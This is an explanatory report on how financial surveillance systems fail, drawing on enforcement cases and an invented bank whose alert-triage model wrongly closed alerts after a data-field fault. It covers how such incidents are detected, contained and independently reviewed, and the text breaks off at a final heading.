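# Human review after AI failures and faulty alerts in financial surveillance

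## Surveillance systems, alerts and the ways they fail

Financial surveillance means checking payments, orders, trades and customers for signs of crime. Banks, brokers and payment firms do most of it themselves, because the law makes them responsible for detecting money laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions breaches, fraud and market abuse among their customers, and for reporting much of it to the authorities. There are far too many records for people to check alone, so software goes through them and raises an alert when a transaction, order, message or customer may need investigation. An analyst then decides what the alert means. Some banks also let software close the alerts that look least promising.

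Financial surveillance systems miss criminals and flag people who have done nothing wrong. After a serious failure, someone has to establish what went wrong, how many cases it affected and what the firm now owes its customers and the authorities. The reviewer starts with the steps an alert normally goes through and looks for the one that failed.

### A payment, from deposit to report

Suppose a shopkeeper in the United States deposits $3,000 in cash ten times in fifteen days, then wires the total abroad. The bank's payment system records the amount, time, account, counterparty and counterparty's country for each transaction. A data feed copies these records to the transaction monitoring system, the software that checks customers' payments for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing or fraud. This system runs a set of alert scenarios on the records. Each scenario consists of the logic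 and settings for detecting one type of suspicious behaviour. The relevant type here is structuring, which means splitting cash to keep each deposit under the $10,000 level at which US banks must report it.

Whether the system flags the shopkeeper depends on calibration, the setting of the thresholds, time windows and other parameters that determine when it raises an alert. A scenario that flags more than $10,000 in cash on a single day misses him, while one that adds up small deposits over fifteen days and triggers at $30,000 catches him. *Suspicious Activity Reporting* gives both settings as examples. It is a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, issued by the FFIEC, the council through which the federal bank supervisors agree on common standards.

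According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026), banks in the Netherlands monitor transactions after they take place, so an alert opens an inquiry but seldom stops a payment. At some banks, a triage model first scores the alert and closes it if the score falls below a set threshold. Closing an alert this way, without a decision by an analyst, is called automatic closure.

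An alert that is not dismissed goes to an analyst, who compares the activity with what the bank knows of the customer's business, searches outside sources and writes up a conclusion. A senior colleague or a committee then typically decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives and analyses them. A US bank has 30 days to file once it has detected facts that may justify a SAR. According to the FFIEC, that period begins only when a proper review has found the activity suspicious, not when the software flags a transaction. An inheritance or a house sale can trigger the same flag as a laundering scheme.

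The bank may also restrict the account or end the relationship. Filing a report doesn't oblige it to do either, and police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so that they can watch it. Still, closures are common. The UK's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counted 222,173 customers whom 35 firms had removed as money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts (Financial Planning Today, *FCA issues more investment fraud warnings despite crime crackdown*). That count doesn't show how many of the customers were innocent.

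### A trade, from order to report

Trade surveillance, which checks orders and trades for signs of insider dealing or market manipulation, uses more detailed records. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires firms to be able to analyse every order that a client places, changes or cancels, every order that the system rejects, and the resulting trades. Cancelled orders matter because a manipulator may place orders intending to cancel them.

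Suppose a client who has never held shares in a company buys a large block three days before a takeover bid lifts the price. A scenario that matches sharp price moves with the trades just before them raises an alert. A surveillance analyst checks the client's past trading and any link to the company, then closes the alert or escalates it. If suspicion remains, the firm sends the market regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025. Of these, 3,124 concerned insider dealing and about nine in ten concerned shares.

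The regulation requires "an appropriate level of human analysis". A firm may pay an outside provider to analyse the data and generate alerts, but it remains fully responsible for the result. It must also keep its analysis, and its reasons for reporting or not reporting, for five years. US practice on payments is looser. The FFIEC's manual advises banks to document a decision not to file a SAR, but joint guidance from the NCUA (2025), the US supervisor of credit unions, and other agencies has since confirmed that this is not required. Someone reviewing old decisions in the US may therefore find no written reason why a payment was not reported.

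### Rules, scores and language models

Fixed rules are the oldest method and still the most common. A rule raises an alert whenever a record meets a set condition, such as a cash deposit above €10,000, so anyone can see why the alert was raised. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wants its members to rely less on rules, but its *Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) recommends them for well-defined risks. A single rule usually covers one kind of behaviour, while laundering schemes often combine several actions that are each unremarkable.

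Machine-learning models produce a score by weighing many features of a customer's behaviour. A supervised model learns from past cases with known outcomes, so it suits crimes the bank has many examples of. An unsupervised model learns without known outcomes and flags accounts that behave unlike the rest. This makes it useful for detecting new schemes, but also more prone to flag unusual but harmless behaviour. The Wolfsberg Group recommends combining all these methods.

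*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) describes how machine learning was first used to rank the alerts from existing rules and later to score activity directly. Banks use both kinds of model, and the difference matters to anyone reconstructing a failure. When a ranking model fails, the closed alert is still on file with its score, whereas a failure in a model that generates alerts may leave only the raw payments to examine.

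Language models were introduced later, and at a later stage, when analysts review alerts. The Wolfsberg Group describes them writing summaries for investigators that explain the signals behind an alert and suggest what to look at next. Lee (2025), in *Retrofitting AI Into Model Risk Management Is Key to Reg AI Adoption*, describes them drafting the alert narrative, the written account of why an alert was closed or escalated, with a citation for each point. Lee, a compliance consultant, argues that this could be more transparent than a human analyst's reasoning. That is plausible for the statements in the draft, but the citations don't reveal facts the model left out, and an analyst who reads only the draft won't notice that they are missing.

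An agent is a language model that does more than draft: it can use other software and choose its own next step. It might pull the account history, search the news and compare the counterparties, then propose or make a decision. The Wolfsberg Group describes the move from generative to agentic AI as a journey and a growing part of its work. Banks and their advisers have so far documented only the assistant's role in any detail. In Lee's account, the first analyst checks the draft before any decision and answers for it. The Dutch Banking Association states that analysts, not automated systems, currently decide whether to file a SAR, and it treats automatic filing as a future step that would need strict quality checks.

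In 2026, rules and scores are used to find the activity, scores also shorten the queue, and language models help people review what is left. The legal duties described above apply to the firm whichever method it uses, but they fit some methods better than others. In a recital to its 2016 regulation, the European Commission referred to alerts produced "in line with predefined parameters". That phrase describes a rule exactly and a learned score only in part, since the bank sets the threshold but not the weights behind the score.

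### Four failures

The simplest failure is a missing alert. A threshold may be set too high, the system may have no scenario for the scheme, or the data may never have arrived. Reviewers see no sign that anything was missed. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes such failures, caused by problems with data and alert logic.

A false alert flags activity that proper investigation shows is not suspicious. It takes up an analyst's time but usually doesn't harm the customer, because the customer never hears of it.

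A wrongly closed alert is one that an analyst or a program dismissed although proper investigation would have found the activity suspicious. The FFIEC calls the decision to file an inherently subjective judgment, and two competent analysts can disagree about the shopkeeper. It tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A closure is wrong when the facts on file, or facts that a reasonable inquiry would have found, clearly pointed to suspicious activity. A closure that only looks bad after an arrest may have been fair at the time. For the authorities, a wrongly closed alert has the same result as no alert, and both count as missed cases.

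The last failure is a harmful action taken on an alert. A harmful alert is one that leads the firm to injure a customer, such as by wrongly freezing or closing an account. Most false alerts are not harmful, but even a reasonable alert can be if the firm responds with a freeze that leaves a wage earner unable to pay rent.

European law treats the last two failures unequally. According to the Dutch Banking Association, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in automated decisions such as blocking a transaction or refusing a customer from July 2027. Its examples do not include closing an alert, for which the association describes a lighter safeguard, random checks by staff. These priorities may be sensible, since a wrong freeze immediately hurts an identifiable person, but they also allow software to dismiss many alerts while staff check only a sample.

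### Why most alerts are false

A bank's surveillance system may be working properly even if nineteen in twenty of its alerts lead nowhere. Nahimana and Gaba note that reported false-positive rates for rule-based systems often exceed 90 to 95 percent. The main reason is that laundering is rare, so even a small error rate across an enormous number of innocent payments produces far more false alerts than there are guilty payments.

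Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is laundering, the prevalence in the synthetic data that Nahimana and Gaba used. Suppose too that a system catches 90 percent of it and wrongly flags just 1 percent of innocent payments. Out of a million payments it flags 900 of the 1,000 guilty ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. In general, with prevalence p, a detection rate r and an error rate f on innocent payments, the share of alerts that are genuine is

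pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

which here comes to about 8 percent. Some 92 percent of the alerts are false, from a detector that most people would call good. To bring the false share down to half, the system could flag no more than about one innocent payment in 1,100.

A bank can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more genuine cases. In an experiment, Nahimana and Gaba set one model's threshold so that roughly nine alerts in ten would be genuine, then ran it over 1.43 million later transactions. It raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, those transactions would include about 1,400 laundering transactions, so the model found fewer than one in twenty. The data were synthetic and a real bank's figures would differ, but the trade-off doesn't depend on the data set.

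A bank can count false alerts because analysts review them, but it can only estimate how many cases its system missed. A manager who judges the system by its false-alert rate therefore overlooks missed cases, and can improve that rate through changes that cause the system to miss more of them.

Limited staffing also makes automatic closure attractive. Nahimana and Gaba treat investigators' capacity as the binding constraint, and argue that nobody can operate a system that produces more alerts than people can review. But the FFIEC's examination procedures for US banks, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, warn against tailoring alert volumes solely to existing staff. Automatic closure seems to address both concerns, because the rules stay sensitive while a model closes the excess alerts. The Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that no such model is perfect, and says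 a bank must decide in advance how much missed suspicious activity it will accept.

For these reasons, a high rate of false alerts is not by itself an incident. A departure from the expected pattern, such as a jump in the rate after a software release, might be one. So might a run of false alerts that ends in frozen accounts.

### The people who check, day to day and afterwards

Banks divide responsibility for a control among three lines: the staff who run it, the staff who oversee it, and internal audit. Alert analysts belong to the first line. The Wolfsberg Group distinguishes two jobs in the second line. Model risk managers carry out model validation, in which people independent of the developers test whether a model is sound and fit for its use. They examine its data, assumptions and thresholds and try it on past cases. Assurance staff check whether controls follow the firm's own policies.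 Auditors, in the third line, review how the whole arrangement is governed, including how analysts handle and escalate alerts.

The Wolfsberg Group thinks financial-crime models are checked too much. Its members complain that overlapping checks make a new model take months to launch instead of weeks, while criminals change their methods faster. The group wants lighter treatment for these models than for those that govern a bank's financial risks, partly because a bank has many controls and no single model is the central point of failure. The complaint about delay is credible, though it comes from the firms that bear the cost. The argument from many controls is weak for a triage model, which scores the alerts that other rules produce. One fault in it can cancel the output of dozens of rules that are working correctly. The group's own criteria also treat a model as more material when the bank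 relies on it alone for a particular risk.

Lee describes four layers in the daily review of alerts: a first-level analyst who decides each alert, a second level that checks decisions as they happen, quality assurance on a selection afterwards, and periodic validation and tuning of the model. The first three focus on whether individual alerts are decided properly.

A post-incident review examines the system over a period of time. The reviewers ask what failed, when the failure began, and which payments and customers it could have affected, including those no analyst saw. They also ask why the daily checks didn't catch it. An analyst can correctly decide every alert she receives while software closes thousands of others before they reach her, and checking her work won't reveal those closures.

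### An invented case

The following bank and its figures are invented. The bank uses rules to raise money-laundering alerts and a machine-learning model to score them from 0 to 1. The model closes every alert that scores below 0.20, and analysts investigate the rest.

On 1 March the invented bank changes its payment system, and from that day the counterparty-country field is blank on some payments. The software accepts blank values, so nothing crashes. But the model treats a blank as domestic, so it can score an alert about money going abroad as if the money were staying in the country.

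On 30 April an analyst answering a police request checks a customer's history and notices an alert that the model had wrongly closed. The bank switches off automatic closure the same day.

| Invented case | January–February | March–April |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Closed automatically | 6,000 (30%) | 12,000 (60%) |
| Passed to analysts | 14,000 | 8,000 |

This was a case of wrongly closed alerts rather than missing ones, because the rules were working as before and the number of alerts did not change. The model closed 6,000 more alerts than in the previous two months, but not all of these were missed cases. Most alerts are false, so many of the extra closures probably dismissed harmless activity that an analyst would also have dismissed. The bank also cannot assume that the other 6,000 closures were sound, because the totals do not show which of the 12,000 involved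 a blank field.

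## Recognising an incident and containing it

The invented bank found the fault in its model only because the police happened to ask about one customer. If they had asked about someone else, the model might have gone on closing alerts for months.

The FCA has seen firms find and fix surveillance faults within weeks, but in extreme cases firms noticed nothing for two years or more. Its *Market Watch 79* describes three unnamed firms whose trade surveillance had a gap for years.

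### Three firms that thought their systems worked

Firm A adopted an outside supplier's system to detect insider dealing. Its alert scenario required both a large price move and a news release, but nobody had switched on the news feed, so it raised no alerts for more than three years. The firm discovered the problem when the FCA asked about possibly suspicious trading for which the firm had sent no STOR.

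Firm B built its own scenario to flag a corporate bond trade if the bond's price moved past a set threshold within a set period afterwards. Because of a coding mistake, the scenario raised an alert only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. This made no difference for popular bonds, which the firm traded all the time. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday, the price jumped on Wednesday, and the firm did no business in that bond on Wednesday, the scenario raised no alert. The mistake lasted several years, until staff on the trading side reported a concern to compliance, who looked for a matching alert and found none.

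Firm C gave some clients a direct connection to a trading venue, so their orders did not pass through the firm's own systems. A separate feed was supposed to copy those orders to the surveillance software every day. For several years, the firm wrongly believed that this was happening.

Firm A's failure should have been the easiest to spot, because anyone counting alerts by scenario would notice a scenario that never produced any. The failures at Firms B and C were harder to spot because both firms kept receiving sensible alerts. Some of Firm B's alerts led to STORs, and the firm took this as evidence that the scenario worked, but good alerts are not evidence that no others are missing.

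Suppose a scenario that works properly would raise 50 alerts on popular bonds and 50 on rarely traded ones, with five genuine alerts in each group. If a fault hides all the alerts on rarely traded bonds, only 50 alerts remain. The share of genuine alerts is still one in ten, so the analysts have no reason to report a problem.

Comparing results with earlier months wouldn't have helped either firm, because both faults had been there since the system went live. A falling alert count, like the one at Dinosaur Merchant Bank, is a useful warning only if the system worked properly before the fall.

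The FCA doesn't describe any of these systems as machine learning. Missing data would also damage a learned model, and the damage may be harder to notice because the model can keep producing plausible scores from incomplete records. This is an inference from how such models work rather than a finding from the three cases.

### Checks on what goes in

Firm C could have found its gap through reconciliation, which means comparing the records a source system sent with those the surveillance system received. Metro Bank lacked an adequate check of this kind on its payment monitoring. JPMorgan had such a check, but it excluded the most important feeds.

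The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), an order from the US derivatives regulator, explains how this happened. The firm reconciled some of its trading data every quarter but exempted data that came directly from exchanges, which staff regarded as a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchange records may well have been accurate, but JPMorgan had not set up the feeds to bring all of them in. Between 2014 and 2021, its surveillance missed billions of order messages on one US exchange, more than 99 percent of the total.

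JPMorgan discovered the problem in June 2021 while connecting a new exchange. Nine months earlier, when it settled a case about spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them), it had told the CFTC that its systems covered more than 40 exchanges. It says it did not know about the gaps at the time. If so, whoever described the coverage was relying on a list of connected exchanges, and nobody had checked what data arrived from each one.

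The invented bank needed to count blank values in each important field as well as the total number of records. Every payment reached the monitoring system, so the totals would have matched despite the fault. A sudden rise on 1 March in payments with a blank country field would have revealed the fault and pointed to its cause.

Firms can also test the system with made-up trades for which the right answer is known. A single test trade would have exposed Firm A's missing news feed. Firm B would have needed a more careful test, with a rarely traded bond and no trade by the firm on the day of the price move. A test that used only popular bonds would have missed the fault.

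Firms do test their scenarios, but often focus on calibration. In 2023 the FCA looked at how nine investment banks tested their models for detecting front-running (trading ahead of a client's order to profit from its effect on the price). Most ran some kind of test every year, and most had written procedures. About half concentrated on calibration. Banks that tested calibration separately from logic, code and data generally tested calibration more often.

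None of the three failures was a calibration problem. Firm B could have kept adjusting its price threshold without finding the extra condition in the code. The FCA acknowledges that nine banks and one type of scenario make a narrow sample, so the review can't show how common this habit is. However, Deane (2026), in *Market abuse regulation*, reports that the FCA still notes problems with data feeds, alert calibration and governance in its priorities for this year.

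Annual testing can also leave a fault undetected for up to a year. The FCA therefore asks whether firms repeat their surveillance tests when they change other systems. The invented bank changed its payment system, and apparently nobody thought of this as a change to the closure model.

### A closure rate that nobody watched

Even without such a test, the invented bank had a very strong signal in its own figures. It raised about 330 alerts a day, and its model normally closed 30 percent of them. Chance alone moves that rate a little from day to day. If every alert has the same probability p of closure, and the outcome for one alert does not affect another, the standard error of the daily rate over n alerts is

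√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/330) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. The standard error measures the typical size of a chance deviation. In March and April the rate was 60 percent, which is 30 points above normal, or about 12 standard errors.

The bank could have set an alarm for any day on which the closure rate moved more than three standard errors, to below 22.5 percent or above 37.5 percent. Under the same assumptions, it would go off by chance about once a year. If the closure rate jumped as soon as the payment system changed, the bank would have been warned at the start of March instead of on 30 April.

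Real alerts are not independent. One customer can cause several in a day, and the model may well close all of them or none. If alerts came in groups of ten that always shared an outcome, 330 alerts would carry only as much information as 33, and the standard error would be about 8 points. A rate of 60 percent would still be nearly four standard errors from normal. A bank can avoid assuming independence by measuring how much its daily rate varied over a period it trusts and setting the alarm from that.

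Detecting smaller faults requires a longer window. On a single day, a rise from 30 to 33 percent is little more than one standard error, so it would go unnoticed. Over a month of 10,000 alerts, the standard error is about half a percentage point if the alerts are independent, and the same rise is obvious. It makes sense to check both the daily and monthly rates, and to break them down by product and customer type so that a large change in one small business is not hidden in the total.

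Nobody at the invented bank noticed the rise because nobody monitored the closure rate. Monitoring the number of alerts raised would not have revealed it, because that number did not change. The analysts' queue did shrink, from about 240 alerts a day to 130, but busy people seldom investigate a drop in their workload.

The closest real case is Community Federal Savings Bank, a New York bank with about $866 million in assets. Its alert triage system closed alerts that needed further review because of faults in the system's logic, data and methodology, according to *In the Matter of Community Federal Savings Bank*, an order from the OCC, which supervises US national banks. The system closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received. The bank's internal auditor failed to identify weaknesses in the wider anti-money-laundering programme. The bank neither admits nor denies these findings,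 and the OCC doesn't describe the system as machine learning.

The order doesn't give the percentage or any sign that it had changed. If it had been high since launch, an alarm based on past rates would never have gone off, and the bank would have needed analysts to review a sample of closed alerts. This check works for both learned scores and fixed logic, because analysts judge the customer's activity and don't need to know how the software reached its decision.

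### Warnings that people ignore

Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes the findings of FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit. The bank's monitoring system gave points to alerts, grouped them by customer and opened a case when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank sampled groups just below 20 points and found that between 38 and 45 percent of them justified a suspicious activity report (SAR), so the threshold was too high.

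The bank kept the threshold until December 2023. Earlier that year, its head of financial crimes had told a senior manager to repeat a test that had highlighted gaps, and the second version concluded that the system was "working as intended". When the bank lowered the threshold and reviewed past activity, it found nearly 8,900 SARs that it should have filed. People inside the bank had known for some time that the system was missing these cases, so a poor test result needs to go to someone who can open an incident without the system owner's permission.

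Another sign was that, for several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or some other outside event. When outsiders prompt a large or growing share of cases, the bank's own monitoring is probably missing suspicious activity. A single request proves little, since every bank receives them.

When a trader raises a concern, the police ask about a customer or a regulator questions a trade, someone should check whether the system raised an alert. If it did not, or if software closed the alert, they should find out why. Firm B discovered its coding mistake this way. If staff investigate only the individual customer, they may deal with that customer correctly but leave the system's fault uncorrected.

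Complaints are better at revealing harmful alerts than missed laundering, because a customer who can't reach her wages will call the bank, while a launderer whose payments went through has no reason to. But the complaints team may record her call as a problem with account access and never connect it to an alert. If the bank linked each complaint about a freeze or closure to the scenario or model that raised the alert, it could see whether one fault was hurting many people.

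### When a fault needs a full review

Surveillance systems often produce small faults, and a firm that opened a full review for each would have too few staff left to handle alerts. If a feed fails overnight and staff reload all the data the next morning, a short record of the fault and the repair is enough. The thresholds below are proposals, not regulatory rules, and a firm would need to adapt them to its size.

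| Criterion | Open a full review if | The invented bank on 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The fault lasted more than a month, or nobody knows when it began | Start date unknown |
| Customers affected | It could have affected more than 1% of customers, or most activity in one product or venue | Number unknown |
| Possible missed reports | Staff find one missed case, and the same fault could have caused others | One wrongly closed alert |
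| Harm | It wrongly restricted several customers, or left one without money for essentials | None known |
| Recurrence | The same cause, or the failure of the same check, appears in an earlier incident | None known |

Any one of these criteria should be enough to open a review. If each criterion carried points and a review opened only above some total, serious cases could easily fall just below a threshold that someone chose by judgement, as Bank of America's 20-point threshold shows.

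The table includes activity because the number of customers alone can be misleading. Most of the orders that JPMorgan failed to monitor on the US exchange came from three trading firms, so counting only customers would have made an enormous gap look trivial.

A recurring fault deserves weight even when it is small, because it suggests that an earlier repair failed or never happened. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on the broker UBS Financial Services, largely because the firm had not made the necessary changes after a 2018 order, as Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) explains. Gaps that the earlier order had identified left more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

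The hypothetical bank immediately meets the test for missed reports. It also meets the test for duration because it doesn't yet know when the fault began. Waiting for better numbers would be a mistake, since the bank needs the review to get them and deadlines for notifying the authorities may already be running.

### When several small errors are one incident

Severity criteria fail if staff assess every error separately. Coinbase Europe, part of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told Insurance Journal (2025) that it made three coding errors, which affected five of its 21 monitoring scenarios in 2021 and 2022. It found them while testing its compliance systems and fixed them within two to three weeks of detection, Banking Dive reports. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) counts 30,442,437 transactions that the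 firm failed to monitor fully and properly, a scale that a description of three quickly repaired errors does not convey. The repair kept the fault from continuing but did not correct the monitoring of transactions that had already passed.

It is sensible to treat errors as one incident when they come from the same software release or data feed, when they affect the same activity, or when the same check should have caught them. The last criterion is easy to overlook. JPMorgan's gaps had numerous causes and affected at least 30 trading venues, so grouping them only by cause would have created many small incidents. But a reconciliation that included direct exchange feeds could have exposed many of the gaps, and the firm needed to know that the lack of this check was a problem everywhere. JPMorgan found the full extent of the gaps through a global review after its first discovery.

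Grouping errors into one large incident makes the investigation longer, and reviewers who find one convincing cause may stop looking for others. Each error therefore needs its own dates, cause and list of affected records, even when one team handles all of them. An error that is still hurting customers should be fixed without waiting for the rest.

### Stopping further damage

Containment means stopping the fault from causing more bad decisions, even before anyone fully understands it. It should start before the firm has settled how serious the incident is. Staff should first save the model version, settings and logs if they can do so in minutes rather than days, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence that reviewers need.

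The invented bank switched off automatic closure, which was the safest choice on 30 April, when it had one bad closure and no explanation. This gives the analysts more work. They had received 14,000 alerts in January and February and only 8,000 in March and April. At the same rate of alerts, they will now receive 20,000 every two months. If they can handle 14,000 in that time, the backlog will grow by 3,000 a month, and re-examining old closures would add to their work. The bank also cannot safely use the model's scores to decide which alerts to read first, because it no longer trusts them.

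Bank of America expected its new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and to require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 investigations a month for each person. An investigation takes much more work than a first look at an alert, so this rate doesn't apply directly to the invented bank. Bank of America also shows the danger of a backlog. In 2024 it had 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned, according to Crowley and Priamursky's *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (2026). They say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, but reading alerts by hand takes much the same work whatever kind of software had been closing them.

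Restoring an earlier version is cheaper and faster when an update to the surveillance system caused the fault. The firm loses the update's improvements, perhaps including protection against a new scheme, and old faults may return. It also needs to test the old version on current data. This would not have helped the invented bank, because its model had not changed and an older copy would probably have treated the same blank fields as domestic. Restoring the old *payment* system might have worked, but it could have interrupted payments for every customer.

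Manual checks take less work than reading every alert, but random checks mostly measure a fault rather than stop it. If a model closes 200 alerts a day, one in 50 of them wrongly, and analysts check ten closures a day at random, they will find about one wrong closure every five days. The model will have made 20 in that time. Checks work much better once the firm knows which alerts the fault affects. When the invented bank has confirmed that blank country fields caused the problem, it could send every alert with a blank country field to an analyst and let the model resume closing some of the others. It would first need evidence that those other closures were sound.

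There may be nothing to switch off when the failure is a missing alert. A firm in Firm C's position would need to search the unmonitored orders by a temporary method, for example a daily list of large trades made shortly before big price moves. This takes analysts' time and will catch only the simpler forms of abuse, but it is better than leaving the venue unmonitored while engineers repair the feed.

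If the fault is producing harmful alerts, the firm urgently needs to pause restrictions on customers. Some of those customers will be criminals, and money that leaves during the pause may be impossible to recover. A narrow pause reduces this risk. The firm can stop imposing new restrictions based only on the faulty alerts while a person reviews existing restrictions, starting with customers who can't pay for food or rent. It must keep any freeze required by sanctions law or a court. The invented bank had no reason to pause restrictions because its fault had dismissed alerts instead of creating them.

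## Who conducts the review

The hypothetical bank has switched off automatic closure and now needs people to find out what went wrong. The staff who built, approved and run the model know it best, but the review may find fault with any of them. The bank needs their knowledge, but it shouldn't let them judge their own work.

### The team

The chair should be a senior person who had no part in building, approving or running the failed system and doesn't report to anyone who did. The chair decides what the team investigates, settles disagreements and signs the findings.

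An investigator who has worked on money laundering cases, or on market abuse cases if trade surveillance failed, judges whether alerts deserved further inquiry. A model validator tests how the software behaved. The validator can't be the one who approved the model, because the team has to ask whether that approval was a mistake. A data engineer retrieves the records and logs and traces each field from one system to the next. At the invented bank, the engineer would follow the counterparty-country field from the new payment system to the model and find where it went blank.

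The model owner, who is responsible for the model's daily performance, takes part as a witness. The owner explains the design, provides the settings and change history, and can correct factual errors in the draft findings but has no vote on them. Legal counsel advises on deadlines and confidentiality. A customer-harm specialist joins if the firm has wrongly frozen or closed accounts. The invented bank can start without this specialist because its fault dismissed alerts. It may need one later, when analysts reopen thousands of alerts involving mostly innocent customers.

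The division of powers below is a proposal, not a legal requirement.

| Role | Supplies evidence | Judges evidence | Approves findings | Can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | No | Yes | Signs for the team | Yes |
| Investigator | No | Yes, on alerts | No | Through the chair |
| Model validator | Test results | Yes, on the model | No | Through the chair |
| Data engineer | Records and logs | No | No | Through the chair |
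| Model owner | Design, settings, changes | No | No | Yes, at once |
| Legal counsel | No | Legal questions only | No | No |
| Customer-harm specialist | Complaints, account histories | Yes, on harm | No | Through the chair |
| Board committee | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Stopping the system means switching off only the part that failed, because a bank can't lawfully stop monitoring its customers. The model owner needs the power to do this at once, because the damage would continue while they waited for a meeting. But the owner shouldn't be able to restart the model without someone else's agreement. With the backlog growing by 3,000 alerts a month, colleagues will press the owner to restart it before anyone understands the fault.

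The board committee can send findings back with questions but shouldn't rewrite them. If it disagrees with the team, the file should contain the team's findings and the committee's reasons for disagreeing.

### When the firm is small

In a payment firm with thirty employees, one person may choose the monitoring software, set its thresholds and decide which suspicious activity reports to file. Such a firm can't fill eight review roles, but it can manage with three people: a director from outside compliance as chair, an outside investigator, and a technical person who didn't set up the system. A lawyer can advise by the hour.

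The head of compliance is then a witness, but she may still have to decide whether to file suspicious activity reports (SARs). In the UK, that duty belongs to a named officer of the firm, even during a review. To limit this conflict of interest, the outside investigator can write a recommendation on each case before the head of compliance decides, and she can record her reasons whenever she departs from it.

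Small firms can get help from consultants who don't meet the strictest tests of independence. The OCC's *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013) separates consultants who examine serious violations from those who only supply expertise a bank lacks. The OCC applies lighter oversight to the second type of work and considers it particularly valuable for community banks. On this basis, a software supplier could reasonably help with repairs, but it shouldn't decide whether its own product caused the failure, even for free.

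### Reviewers inside and outside the firm

A firm can often choose whether its second line, its internal auditors or an outside firm conducts the review. In serious cases, a regulator or court may choose for it.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who receives its report | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second line | The firm | Senior management | A contained fault in a model it did not approve |
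| Internal audit | The firm | The board's audit committee | A fault that the first two lines missed |
| Outside firm | The firm | Ideally the board | A large lookback, or a dispute among managers |
| Skilled person | The FCA, or the firm with FCA approval | The FCA, sometimes through the firm | A firm whose own account the FCA can't rely on |
| Monitor | A court or regulator, often from the firm's candidates | The court or regulator | Long oversight after serious violations |

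Second-line staff can start within days and already understand the firm's models, but they often validated the model that failed or wrote the policy it followed. Internal auditors are further from the daily work, but they may have nobody who can test a machine-learning model, and they may have previously given the system a good report. At Community Federal Savings Bank, the internal auditor had missed weaknesses in the wider programme, so it would have been poorly placed to judge why nobody noticed them.

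Outside firms can supply dozens of trained analysts for a lookback, a review of past activity to find what a faulty system missed. Metro Bank brought in two such firms. Law360's *How Transaction Lookbacks Can Guide Fintech Companies* says an in-house team can do the work if it has enough trained people and no conflict of interest, but argues that most lookbacks need an outside consultant. Staff shortages are real, but the argument comes from a law firm that advises on such reviews.

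Outside consultants also have a conflict of interest, because the bank pays them and may hire them again. JD Supra quotes a critic who feared they could become "simply puppets of the big banks that pay their fees". The OCC's 2013 guidance addresses this partly by requiring the bank to list all the work the consultant did for it over at least the previous three years. The OCC also considers the fees as a share of the consultant's revenue. It can meet the consultant without the bank present, read every draft and working paper, and learn immediately of any material disagreement that the bank and consultant cannot resolve.

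These tests apply when the OCC orders a review, but a bank could use them voluntarily. The US Treasury inspector general's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks’ Use of Independent Consultants* examined whether OCC staff followed their own rules. It found that they generally did, although in one case a senior official should have reviewed a decision on independence and did not. This is evidence that staff followed the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the consultants reached the right conclusions.

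### Skilled persons and monitors

In the UK, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA obtain a report from a skilled person, an expert whom it appoints or approves. The skilled person may be an accountant, a lawyer, a compliance consultant or a technologist. Under *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, the firm pays for the work whether the firm or the FCA appoints the skilled person.

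Who appoints the skilled person still affects how the report reaches the FCA. If the FCA makes the appointment, the skilled person reports directly to it. If the firm does, they normally report through the firm, which can usually comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. These comments can correct mistakes, but they also let the firm argue over the wording. The FCA can talk to the skilled person during the work, which makes it harder for the firm to soften a finding unnoticed.

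A skilled person's report suits questions that need expert analysis or recommendations. Under its guidance, the FCA prefers to use its ordinary investigation powers if it only wants historical evidence to decide whether to punish a firm. The FCA also considers whether the firm should reasonably have done the work itself, so a firm that conducts a credible review early may avoid a more expensive one.

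The FCA seldom uses this tool for market surveillance. Its *Information on S166 notices for RTS 22 transaction reporting or market surveillance* (2025) lists one such review in 2021, none in 2022, one in 2023, two in 2024 and three in 2025 up to October. Seven reviews in almost five years are too few to establish a trend. The figures exclude anti-money-laundering work, so they don't show how often the FCA orders a review after a failure like the invented bank's.

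Courts and regulators impose monitors, usually as part of a settlement, to watch a firm repair its controls and to report on its progress, often for years. This makes monitors good at noticing when repairs stall but poorly suited to the first weeks of an incident, when someone has to save the logs and find the fault.

### What regulators ordered at JPMorgan

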